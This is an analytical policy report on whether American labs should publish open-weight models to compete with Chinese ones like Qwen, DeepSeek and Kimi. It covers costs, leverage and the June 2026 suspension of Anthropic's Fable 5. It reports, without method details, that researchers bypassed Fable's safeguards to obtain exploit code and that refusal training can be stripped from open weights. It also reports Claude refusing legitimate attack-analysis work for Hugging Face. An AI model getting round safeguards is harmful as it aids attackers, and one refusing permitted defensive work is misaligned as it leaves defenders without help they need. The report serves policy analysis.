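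American chip and cloud companies already earn money from Chinese models, because many customers run them on American servers. An American model would add to this income only if it attracted new users or kept existing ones from moving to Chinese hardware. There are early signs of such a move. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model with a data format that it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chip makers had its latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026. But Sharma writes that moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes days, not years. Little of the American companies' income is therefore at risk for now, though they could lose more if software and engineering skills come to depend on Chinese chips.

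Nvidia has the clearest interest in preventing this, and Sharma describes it as an exception among American companies because it offers to help foreign governments build their own AI. Other American companies could lose income, though. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists damage to the revenue of American frontier laboratories among five reasons for China's strategy. A free American model could also reduce that revenue, which would be a loss to the United States.

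### Standards, values and hidden flaws

Many governments and companies worry that whoever supplies the most popular models will influence the rules for AI. Luong warns that if developers everywhere start from Chinese base models, China will shape the architecture, data formats and security features of the systems they build. The precedent is Huawei, which declared more patents essential to the 5G standard than any other company while selling network equipment around the world.

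China is trying to shape international rules for AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links China's ambition to set the rules to the growing strength of its models. So far this is evidence of ambition more than of influence. None of these accounts identifies a standard that a country adopted because its developers used Qwen. The most popular model may also change within months, before countries finish negotiating a standard, which can take years.

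A model's built-in values affect users much sooner, because a model that avoids a political subject does so from the first day. Chinese developers who want to offer their models legally at home must follow content rules that affect both the training data and the finished model. Stanford HAI cites investigations that found the censorship fairly easy to remove, and many business users don't mind it. The censorship matters more where nobody checks for it, such as in a teaching tool that a small company built on an unmodified model.

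The evidence on security is mixed. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found DeepSeek's models on average 12 times more susceptible than comparable American ones to jailbreaking, the use of prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI, which reports the finding, also notes that there is no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems. A company that switched to a better-protected American model would be safer immediately, which is probably the strongest security reason to prefer one. A closed American model would also serve this purpose if the company could afford it and could send its data to the provider.

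### What DeepSeek and Alibaba gained from Japan and Singapore

Some countries are using foreign open-weight models to build national models meant to work well in local languages. This is the deepest adoption a supplier could hope for, so these projects are a good test of what the supplier gains from it.

Rakuten (2026), the Japanese internet company, released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026 and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. A programme of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry paid part of the training cost. In its press release, Rakuten credited "the best from the open source community" but didn't name any Chinese company. Homeland Security Newswire reported that people who looked at the configuration files discovered that Rakuten had built on DeepSeek V3. Hugging Face's *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, which describes a compressed version, also lists DeepSeek V3's architecture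 and 671 billion weights.

DeepSeek's visible gain was small. Rakuten didn't credit it at the launch, and neither the press release nor the model's public page mentions paying DeepSeek or involving it in running the model. In late July, Rakuten's page on Hugging Face showed only 81 downloads in the previous month. That figure doesn't measure use inside Rakuten, but it suggests that few outside developers were coming to DeepSeek's technology through Rakuten's model.

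Other Japanese companies have done what Rakuten did. Six of the ten best models from Japanese companies built on DeepSeek or Qwen, according to a Nikkei ranking that TrendForce reported. This adds to the reputation of Chinese laboratories and gives Japanese engineers experience with Chinese models. An American supplier could expect similar benefits, but also a similar lack of income.

Singapore's Sea-Lion, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, has benefited the companies whose open models it builds on. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the third generation, one built on Meta's Llama and the other on Google's Gemma. In late 2025, TechNode (2025) reported that the national programme had moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba Cloud provided technical support, and the new model was trained on an additional 100 billion tokens of Southeast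 Asian text. AI Singapore, the organisation behind Sea-Lion, contributed regional data and evaluated the model.

The programme still used American models, though, and built a version of the fourth generation on Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes how Google Cloud provided machines and Google helped with the training. Google and Alibaba both gained a working relationship with a government programme, and Google's cloud hosted some of the training. Stanford HAI suggests that Singapore's choice of Qwen may bring Alibaba Cloud more business across the region. In both cases the opportunity came from the help that accompanied the weights. Rakuten's press release doesn't mention any such help from DeepSeek.

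AI Singapore later returned to Alibaba for a newer base model. Its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a model built on Qwen3.6. So the programme does want newer versions of its suppliers' models, but it has used models from three companies in two countries and can choose among them.

### Can a free model give its maker leverage?

The main objection to the strategic case for open weights is that a published model provides very little leverage, meaning the ability to influence a user by threatening to withhold something it needs. The user has its own copy, which keeps working whatever the maker or its government does. The Jamestown Foundation compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, through which Beijing offered development finance to poorer countries. But a bank can withhold the next payment on a project, whereas China has already handed over its published models.

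Sharma replies that users depend on the supplier for new releases. A model that was excellent last year may be inadequate today, so a government that has built its services around one model family must keep returning to its supplier. Beijing has reportedly considered export restrictions that would let it decide who gets the next Chinese models. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people have predicted an end to China's open releases since January 2025, but the releases have continued.

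How much pressure a supplier could apply depends on the user's alternatives. A ministry that lost access to the next version could keep the old one and miss the improvement, or pay to switch to a rival's model and accept any difference in quality. It would choose the less harmful option, so the supplier could threaten no more harm than that option would cause. That harm is small when several laboratories offer models of similar quality and switching is easy. Sharma accepts that dependence is shallow today, and describes a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter as a shopper. She expects dependence to deepen if adapted models, software and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese model families faster than users can move them.

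The next version is also hard to use as a threat. A laboratory cannot publish weights for the whole world and keep them from one country, because anyone can pass on a copy. To punish one government, it would have to stop publishing to everyone and give up the adoption it had worked to win. It could much more easily refuse a particular customer technical help, cloud services, chips or early access. This fits Sharma's history of telecommunications. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in financing to build a national network, and the country later had to divide its follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. Equipment, debt and services made Ethiopia dependent, and a file of weights brings none of these by itself.

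Open models also appeal to other countries partly because Washington lacks leverage over those who use them. Foreign governments have reason to be wary. In January 2025, Washington limited many countries' access to computing power with a rule that it withdrew by May, and in June 2026 it shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models. A published American model is a more convincing offer because Washington can't take it back. If the United States attached conditions that restored its control, its open models would lose much of that appeal.

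The more realistic strategic gain is defensive. If a competitive American open model were available, Beijing would gain less from closing Chinese models, because users of Qwen or DeepSeek could switch to the American one. The United States would have this benefit for as long as the model was available and competitive, even if most developers never switched.

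## What would American labs have to release to win those developers, and who would pay?

To replace Qwen or Kimi, an American open model would have to do the work companies now use them for, at a similar price. The two House committees gathered the most detailed public evidence about that work by questioning Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees also examined whether American firms must choose between expensive proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

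### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor wanted

Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support. One runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). At that volume, a small saving on each request adds up. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Jones's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026).

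DoorDash has tried more models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way. The threshold for "non-trivial" was only $5,000 in computing and serving costs, so the number shows wide experimentation more than deep dependence. DoorDash said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately.

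Cursor's needs are harder to meet. Its maker, Anysphere, says that Composer 2, the coding model it built on Kimi K2.5, performs comparably to top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Cursor's customers can compare Composer 2 directly with those models, so Anysphere needed a very strong base model. A model good enough to summarise support calls might be no use to Anysphere.

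All three companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, latency (how quickly a model responds) and flexibility, according to Uren's (2026) review of the committees' report for Lawfare. Country of origin is not among these criteria. Airbnb contrasted the "limited flexibility" of proprietary models with the "full flexibility" of open-weight ones. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies expects companies to ignore security in pursuit of lower costs (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash, at least, treats the models' output as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files.

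Jason Warner, co-chief executive of Poolside, an American AI company that sells its own open model, sees a "vast, vast degree of want" for a leading American one. The three companies' answers suggest that being American would help a model that was already about as good and as cheap as its Chinese rivals, but wouldn't make up for its being worse. That could change for federal contractors if Congress barred Chinese models from their government work, as the committees recommend.

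American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when a customer buys access from a provider, according to Uren's account of the committees' findings. The committees didn't compare the cost of running open models on private servers. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference between closed and open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that competition among hosts pushes an open model's price towards the cost of computing. An equally efficient American open model should therefore cost customers about the same as a Chinese one without any subsidy for using it, but someone would still have to pay to train it.

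### What American companies offer now

Many American organisations publish open models, including several that started or resumed in the summer of 2026. The table lists the main organisations and where their money comes from.

| Maker | Open-weight models | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Glimmer (August 2026, 30 billion weights) and Muse Spark Open (October 2026, 816 billion) | Advertising |
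| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 family | Chip sales |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Paid access to closed models |
| Google | Gemma family | Advertising and cloud services |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit | Olmo family, with training data and code | Donations and grants |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling (July 2026) | Investors, including Nvidia |
| Poolside | Laguna S 2.1 (July 2026) | Investors, including Nvidia |
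| Arcee AI | A large general model | Investors |
| Reflection AI | First model due in late 2026 | Investors, including Nvidia |

Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes how Arcee bet much of its remaining cash in late 2025 on a single model, which it trained in a 33-day run. The model succeeded, but a small company that risks so much on one model can't be sure of paying for the next.

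Meta's release is the most ambitious. In August it said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and on 15 October it released an open version, Muse Spark Open, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports. Meta gave this version extra safety training because users would run it outside the company's controls, and calls it the most capable American open-weight model.

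Meta's model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token, but the machine must still hold all of them in memory. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) describes a setup with two Apple desktop computers that have 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, the model would take up about 816 gigabytes and fit in their combined 1,024 gigabytes. Kimi K3 would not fit, because it would need about 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight. A company that wants a powerful model on modest hardware might therefore choose Meta's, even if Kimi did better on tests.

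Kimi K3 does score higher on at least one test, a programming test on which it got 85 and Muse Spark Open got 76.4. Those figures are Meta's own, which Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports from the technology site SiliconANGLE. Meta's model scored higher on a test of choosing and using software tools. Scores also depend on how the tester sets up each model, so two tests are weak evidence for an overall ranking.

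Independent judgements are less favourable to the American models. The best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the most recent independent ranking that the House committees reviewed. That ranking may predate Muse Spark Open, but a month after Meta's release, Uren still thought the American models were "just not as good as the Chinese ones".

Some models that American companies distribute are also Chinese in origin. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Claude refused much of the work because its safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then used a version of GLM-5.2, trained by the Chinese company Z.ai, that the American company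 Nvidia had compressed to run faster.

### Why the companies' incentives differ

Open weights make it hard to recover the cost of training. A lab that spends $100 million on a model and expects to sell 100 trillion tokens over the model's life (both figures are illustrative) must charge $1 per million tokens on top of its running costs to break even. If the lab publishes the weights, a rival host can offer the same model without that extra dollar, because the rival did not pay for the training.

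The original developer can still keep some customers, as Moonshot has. It could also use its licence to charge large commercial users, as some Chinese developers now do, but that would make the model less attractive to the companies that use it most. Otherwise the money for training has to come from another business, investors or the public.

Nvidia has such a business in chips, so it can gain from open models even if it earns nothing from them directly. It has become one of the largest backers of American open-weight start-ups, including Reflection AI, which has raised more than $2 billion. Mint reports that the American open-weight field remains small outside Nvidia and the companies it has backed. The field therefore depends heavily on the strategy of one company, which can also sell chips to people who run Chinese models.

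Cloud companies have a similar interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all distribute the weights of Muse Spark Open, and several smaller companies charge customers to run it. They can earn money from the model without paying to train it. The chip maker AMD, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Arcee also signed the open letter that Microsoft published.

OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make their money mainly from paid access, so a free model close to their best would compete with the product that pays for their research. The Manhattan Institute says the leading labs don't even publish their older models, partly because they fear distillation. OpenAI did publish gpt-oss, but as a separate product. It has also cut prices on some of its high-end models to make them more competitive, according to Mint. Lower prices may keep customers who care mainly about cost, but they don't give Airbnb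 the control it wants over the model.

Chinese laboratories may have chosen openness because they had less revenue to lose. The House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness* quotes a witness named Chilson, who said they got ahead in open models partly because "they had no alternative", as they couldn't keep up with American frontier models. A laboratory that can't sell the best closed model gives up less revenue by publishing a good open one. The same reasoning helps explain Meta's return to open weights.

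### Zuckerberg's argument and Meta's interest

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the fullest corporate case for American open models in a 6,500-word essay on 10 August 2026, the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports its main points. Zuckerberg argues that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models are needed to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot. He opposes restricting access to foreign models and wants American ones to be the best in the world. He says this requires Washington to remove hurdles American developers face, including disadvantages in training data.

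The argument about competition is sound but incomplete. A ban on Qwen would leave American companies with fewer choices and would not help win developers in Jakarta. But Meta would benefit commercially from nearly everything Zuckerberg asks for. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses less revenue by giving models away than OpenAI or Anthropic would, and free models put pressure on those companies' prices. Easier access to training data would also help Meta's closed models. Nolan adds that Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the company wanted to reassure investors and attract users and government support.

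Meta's own releases also only partly fit his argument about concentrated power. When Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 in August, the model was its most advanced on the market. By the time the open version came out, Meta had a stronger family, Muse Wonder, which it offers only through its own paid services. Publishing its former best model still gives developers much more than they had, but Meta keeps sole control of its most powerful system, just as its closed rivals do with theirs.

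Zuckerberg's commercial motives affect how long developers can count on new open models, though they don't make the models less useful. Meta already turned away from open weights once, after Llama 4. If Muse becomes a commercial success, Meta will have more revenue to protect and less reason to release weights.

### Who else could pay

The House committees want the government to share the cost. They propose a national American open-weight initiative, which would help developers build a substitute for Kimi. Their 12 recommendations also include a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI components inside a product. These two measures would let a customer see that Composer 2 contains Kimi, but wouldn't help anyone replace it.

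The initiative would offer public computing power, shared testing facilities and "anchor demand from federal procurement", meaning the government would be a large, reliable first customer. That demand could help finance the next model, but only if the money reached the developer. An agency can run an open model through any host, and an ordinary computing contract would pay the host. The government would have to buy something from the developer itself, such as adaptation, support or early work on a new version. Uren also describes an idea for a prize competition for solving a hard technical problem, like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Because a prize would pay for results, a small laboratory would still need money to train its entry.

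The committees would also find a lawful way for qualified American developers to distill frontier models, which means training on their outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities taken from American models, so permitted distillation would give American developers the advantage that Chinese developers are accused of taking. Meta already has this advantage because it distilled Muse Glimmer from its own larger model, but Arcee has no larger model of its own to distill. Much of the burden would fall on OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be helping to train free competitors, and Uren expects their lobbyists to object.

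In 2025, Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project called for at least one American laboratory with more than 10,000 leading AI chips, devoted to open models. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, 10,000 chips would cost about $220 million a year, before salaries and data. In *The White House's plan for open models*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert notes that a start-up that wants 1,000 chips at a low price often has to commit for two or three years. The AI Action Plan's proposed market for computing power could shorten such commitments, but small groups would still have to raise the money.

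Public support has been smaller so far. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project at Ai2, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Together, these would cover about eight months of the illustrative chip bill. Nvidia says the project is meant to give researchers models and software at little or no cost. The models are valuable for science because Ai2 also publishes how it made them, but the project wasn't meant to replace Kimi in a commercial coding tool.

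In July 2026 the Energy Department also announced an open-weight scientific model, Genesis-Science-1, as part of its Genesis Mission. Arcee AI (2026) will train the model, while the national laboratories supply data, realistic tasks and expert evaluation. The planned tasks include modernising old scientific software and running simulations. Arcee must also secure the computing power, the largest expense, though the start-up recently staked much of its cash on one training run. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the department sought ideas in August for a wider initiative.

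Congress has done more to promote American open models than to pay for them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Legis1 lists as H.R. 10152, would have the Commerce Department support their use by identifying barriers and working with companies. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The bill is still at an early stage and next goes to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. The department would also regularly publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attacks that provision as a double standard. Neither measure would pay for a training run. The act might lead more firms to try an American model that already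 suited them, but it wouldn't give Anysphere a better base for its next product.

Brookings is more hopeful that the market can pay. It notes that open-weight companies already sell hosting, customization and software agents that carry out tasks inside a business. Investors have put far less money into these companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic. But Brookings cites Linux and Android as precedents for profitable businesses built on open systems, though it admits the analogy is imperfect.

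Linux and Android are funded differently. Many companies contribute improvements to Linux, so no single one has to pay for the whole system, whereas one developer usually has to pay for a model's main training run before anyone can use the result. Android is a closer match for Meta or Nvidia, because Google pays for it and earns money from the advertising and app sales it brings. This approach is more promising for large companies with another source of income than for a start-up whose only asset is the model it releases.

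### Would small and mid-size models be enough?

Small models could win substantial use at modest cost. They account for most downloads of open models, and many jobs don't need anything larger. Brookings gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which needs a model on board because it can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre. A good small or mid-size model may also be able to handle Airbnb's summaries and much of DoorDash's work, though neither company has published a test that would show whether it could.

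American companies are well placed to supply these models. A company with a powerful closed model can distil smaller ones from it, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer, and give them away while keeping its best model closed. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss already have many users. Public money would help most with smaller developers that have no large model to distil, and with uses that attract little commercial interest, such as models for less common languages.

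Much of the traffic on services such as OpenRouter goes to large models, and a company choosing a base for a flagship coding product like Cursor will want the strongest model it can get. To win that company, an American open model has to be about as good as the best Chinese open model at the time, though it doesn't have to match the best closed model. The gap between those two standards may be small for now, since reports said Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American systems when it came out. As Chinese open models get closer to the frontier, an American lab has to release a more capable model to compete with them, which puts more of its paid business at risk.

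Developers also need to know that another model will follow. The Manhattan Institute argues that developers choose Chinese models largely because American releases are occasional and unpredictable, and it proposes giving labs an antitrust exemption in return for releasing models on a regular schedule. Predictability matters most to customers like DoorDash, which might need half a year to replace an important model. It may matter less to developers who rent models and can switch in a day, so a regular schedule without better models would probably win only part of the market.

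A steady supply of American small and mid-size models would therefore give many companies an alternative if Chinese releases stopped or became too expensive. It probably wouldn't be enough to take the lead among developers who build demanding products. That would require someone to keep publishing near-frontier models. Reflection AI raised $2 billion before releasing its first open model, which gives an idea of how expensive this could be. Current public programmes are far too small to pay for it. Near-frontier American open models now depend mainly on Meta and Nvidia, and either company could stop publishing them when doing so no longer benefits its business.

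## What does a release give away that a hosted model does not?

Meta and Nvidia can't take back the models they have already published, even if they stop publishing new ones. Whoever downloads the weights gets a working model, a base for further training, and unlimited answers for distillation. Customers of a hosted model get only the answers, and the developer can stop supplying them.

### What the weights contain

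Training a strong model takes an enormous amount of computation, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result without doing any of it. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing one in ordinary use. If a model was trained on 30 trillion tokens (an illustrative figure), the recipient saves the computation that model would need to process 90 trillion. That is about half the tokens that all the models on OpenRouter processed in a week of October 2026.

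A release also makes distillation, which is training a new model on another model's outputs, easier. A company that hosts a model can detect and close an account that sends millions of systematic questions, but nobody can cut off a person running their own copy. That person can also see the probability the model gave to every possible next token, which hosted services usually hide or show only in part. Training on these probabilities can teach a new model more than training on the finished text.

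Hosting makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Aaj TV, *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

Without the training data and the developer's private methods, the recipient can't rebuild the model from scratch or make its successor in the same way. But the architecture is visible, which is how people recognised DeepSeek V3 in Rakuten's model.

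### How far computing power limits a rival state

A download doesn't include the chips to run the model. Suppose the United States and a rival state use the same published model, but the United States has ten times as many suitable chips. Each copy the rival runs would be just as capable, but the rival could run only a tenth as many at once. That would matter a great deal for work that needs very many copies, such as searching a whole population's messages or automating AI research. Training the model further at large scale would also need chips the rival might not have.

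Washington can therefore still influence what a rival does with published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that access to advanced American hardware helps China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) modernise. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, adds that the PLA has asked suppliers for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and that Chinese developers trained many of the models it wants on US-designed chips.

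Computing power is a much weaker limit on tasks that need only a few copies of a model. Meta's Muse Spark Open can run on two desktop computers with enough memory, which almost any state or well-funded criminal organisation could afford. That setup could look for flaws in a program or give expert advice to a small group.

A shortage of chips may also make published weights more valuable to a rival, because it would not need to use its scarce chips to train such a model itself. Luong finds that openness has helped Chinese labs innovate close to the frontier despite significant limits on their computing power. Chip controls would still be useful after an American release, but they would do more to limit how much China used the model than to limit its access to the model's abilities.

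### What the developer can no longer do

A company that hosts a model can see what people ask it. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, points out that the developer of an open model cannot watch for dangerous uses this way, because the model runs on other people's hardware. The drawback of monitoring for customers is that the host may keep their data. Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards, and a company like Orange might choose open weights to avoid that.

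The host can also repair faults after launch. Some safeguards are classifiers, small separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. They run alongside the model on the developer's servers, so the developer can improve them without changing the model. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

The developer builds other safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. These safeguards remain in the published weights, but users can remove or bypass them, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains. The developer can publish a new version that corrects a fault, but it can't make anyone install it. Most companies would probably want the correction, but an attacker who benefits from the fault would keep the old copy.

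Finally, a host can choose its customers and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model can set conditions in a licence, but it may not know who is breaking them. If it withdraws the model from its own site, and American cloud companies agree to stop serving it, many ordinary users will lose access, but anyone who has saved the weights can keep using it.

All these powers depend on keeping the weights secret. If a foreign intelligence service stole them, it would get much of what a public release would have given it, while researchers and companies would get none of the benefits of a release.

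### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's clearest use of the option to withhold came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. It offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, through Project Glasswing.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals.

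The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, while its other models stayed available. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

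The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 law as the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

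Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, people around the world could have copied them before the order arrived. Commerce could have told American websites and cloud companies to remove the model, but copies abroad would have kept working, and Anthropic couldn't have added the new classifier to any of them. Because Fable and Mythos share a model, anyone who removed Fable's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most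 skilled human experts. Anthropic could offer one version to the public and another to chosen defenders only because it hosted both.

The suspension probably prevented little harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. The company had an interest in this result, and outsiders can't compare it with the government's evidence. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI tested its old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

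Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier model releases. June's events are good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but weak evidence that this withdrawal was necessary. The suspension also could not undo anything people had done with Fable during its first three days.

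### How the suspension looked from abroad

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off hosted models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after the company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for future models, but he said the department could reimpose them.

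Lutnick's public explanation may have made matters worse. He wrote that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). A European bank or an Indonesian ministry could reasonably ask what would happen if its interests differed from Washington's.

American companies lost access too. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that software they had bought might call Fable without their knowledge, especially if the software automatically switched to Anthropic's newest model. Companies with foreign employees or contractors had to work out who could reach the model through internal tools.

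Willison links the industry's letter defending open weights to the Fable suspension, which gave companies reason to fear further government action. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* likewise presents open models as protection against government interference with access to information and services.

But open weights don't make a country fully independent. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, says Europe is choosing between closed American models and open Chinese ones. It warns that Europeans who adopt the Chinese models uncritically will exchange one dependency for another. An open American model would give them a third option, but the United States would not have the power over that model that it used in June.

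### What Amodei proposes

In the July statement Anthropic published, Amodei opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He treats the rise of authoritarian states and the misuse of AI as separate threats that need different remedies.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether such models are published, because a government could train the most dangerous one in secret and give it only to its army and security services. In response, he would deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, crack down on smuggling, and act against large-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models within a few months of the frontier but not past it.

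Amodei also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their makers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may increase these dangers because developers can't easily guard, monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that stopping legitimate American businesses from using open models wouldn't help, since they are unlikely to be the attackers. He instead wants mandatory safety testing before release, with an exemption for weaker models.

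Amodei acknowledges that the testing would have to be global to work, because an American rule can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing. He thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons, since they threaten China too. A commentary in Tech Policy Press takes a similar position on domestic rules, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but arguing that their developers should still have to reduce the risks to acceptable levels.

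Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from restrictions on distillation and from any rule that made open releases harder. Amodei denies that he wants to protect American AI companies from competition, and his opposition to a ban on Chinese models is consistent with that. His proposals also have merits regardless of his motives.

But his statement is mainly about Chinese models, and what it says about authoritarian states is less convincing when applied to American models. Amodei argues that China can't train the most powerful models without American chips. If so, an American company that published one would give China a model it couldn't have trained itself. China still couldn't use the model on as large a scale as the United States, but the release would weaken the chip controls he relies on.

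### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders

Amodei also disagrees with the industry letter that Microsoft published about security. Its signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many teams can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more than defenders, and wants to settle the question by testing.

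The comparison with open-source software only partly helps. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers can fix it, and users who want protection will install the new version. A researcher who discovers that a published model gives dangerous help can warn others and study the cause, but can't change an attacker's copy. The letter is therefore more persuasive about research into safeguards than about getting people to use them.

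Cybersecurity is the better test case for the signatories. A program's owner can search it for flaws with the same model an attacker would use, then send a fix to millions of machines. Closed models may refuse to help with this work, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July break-in and had to use a Chinese open model instead. Anthropic's new classifier probably made such refusals somewhat more common.

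But hosting can give defenders a head start. Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos while the public had only the restricted version. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Defenders with early access could use that time to fix important software before attackers had an equally good model of their own.

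Only organisations the developer selects would get this advantage, and a small hospital or start-up might not be among them. Even large companies can take months to update old systems. For cybersecurity, then, there is a reasonable case for letting chosen defenders use a new model first and giving others open models later, because publishing the most capable model on the first day would give up the defenders' head start.

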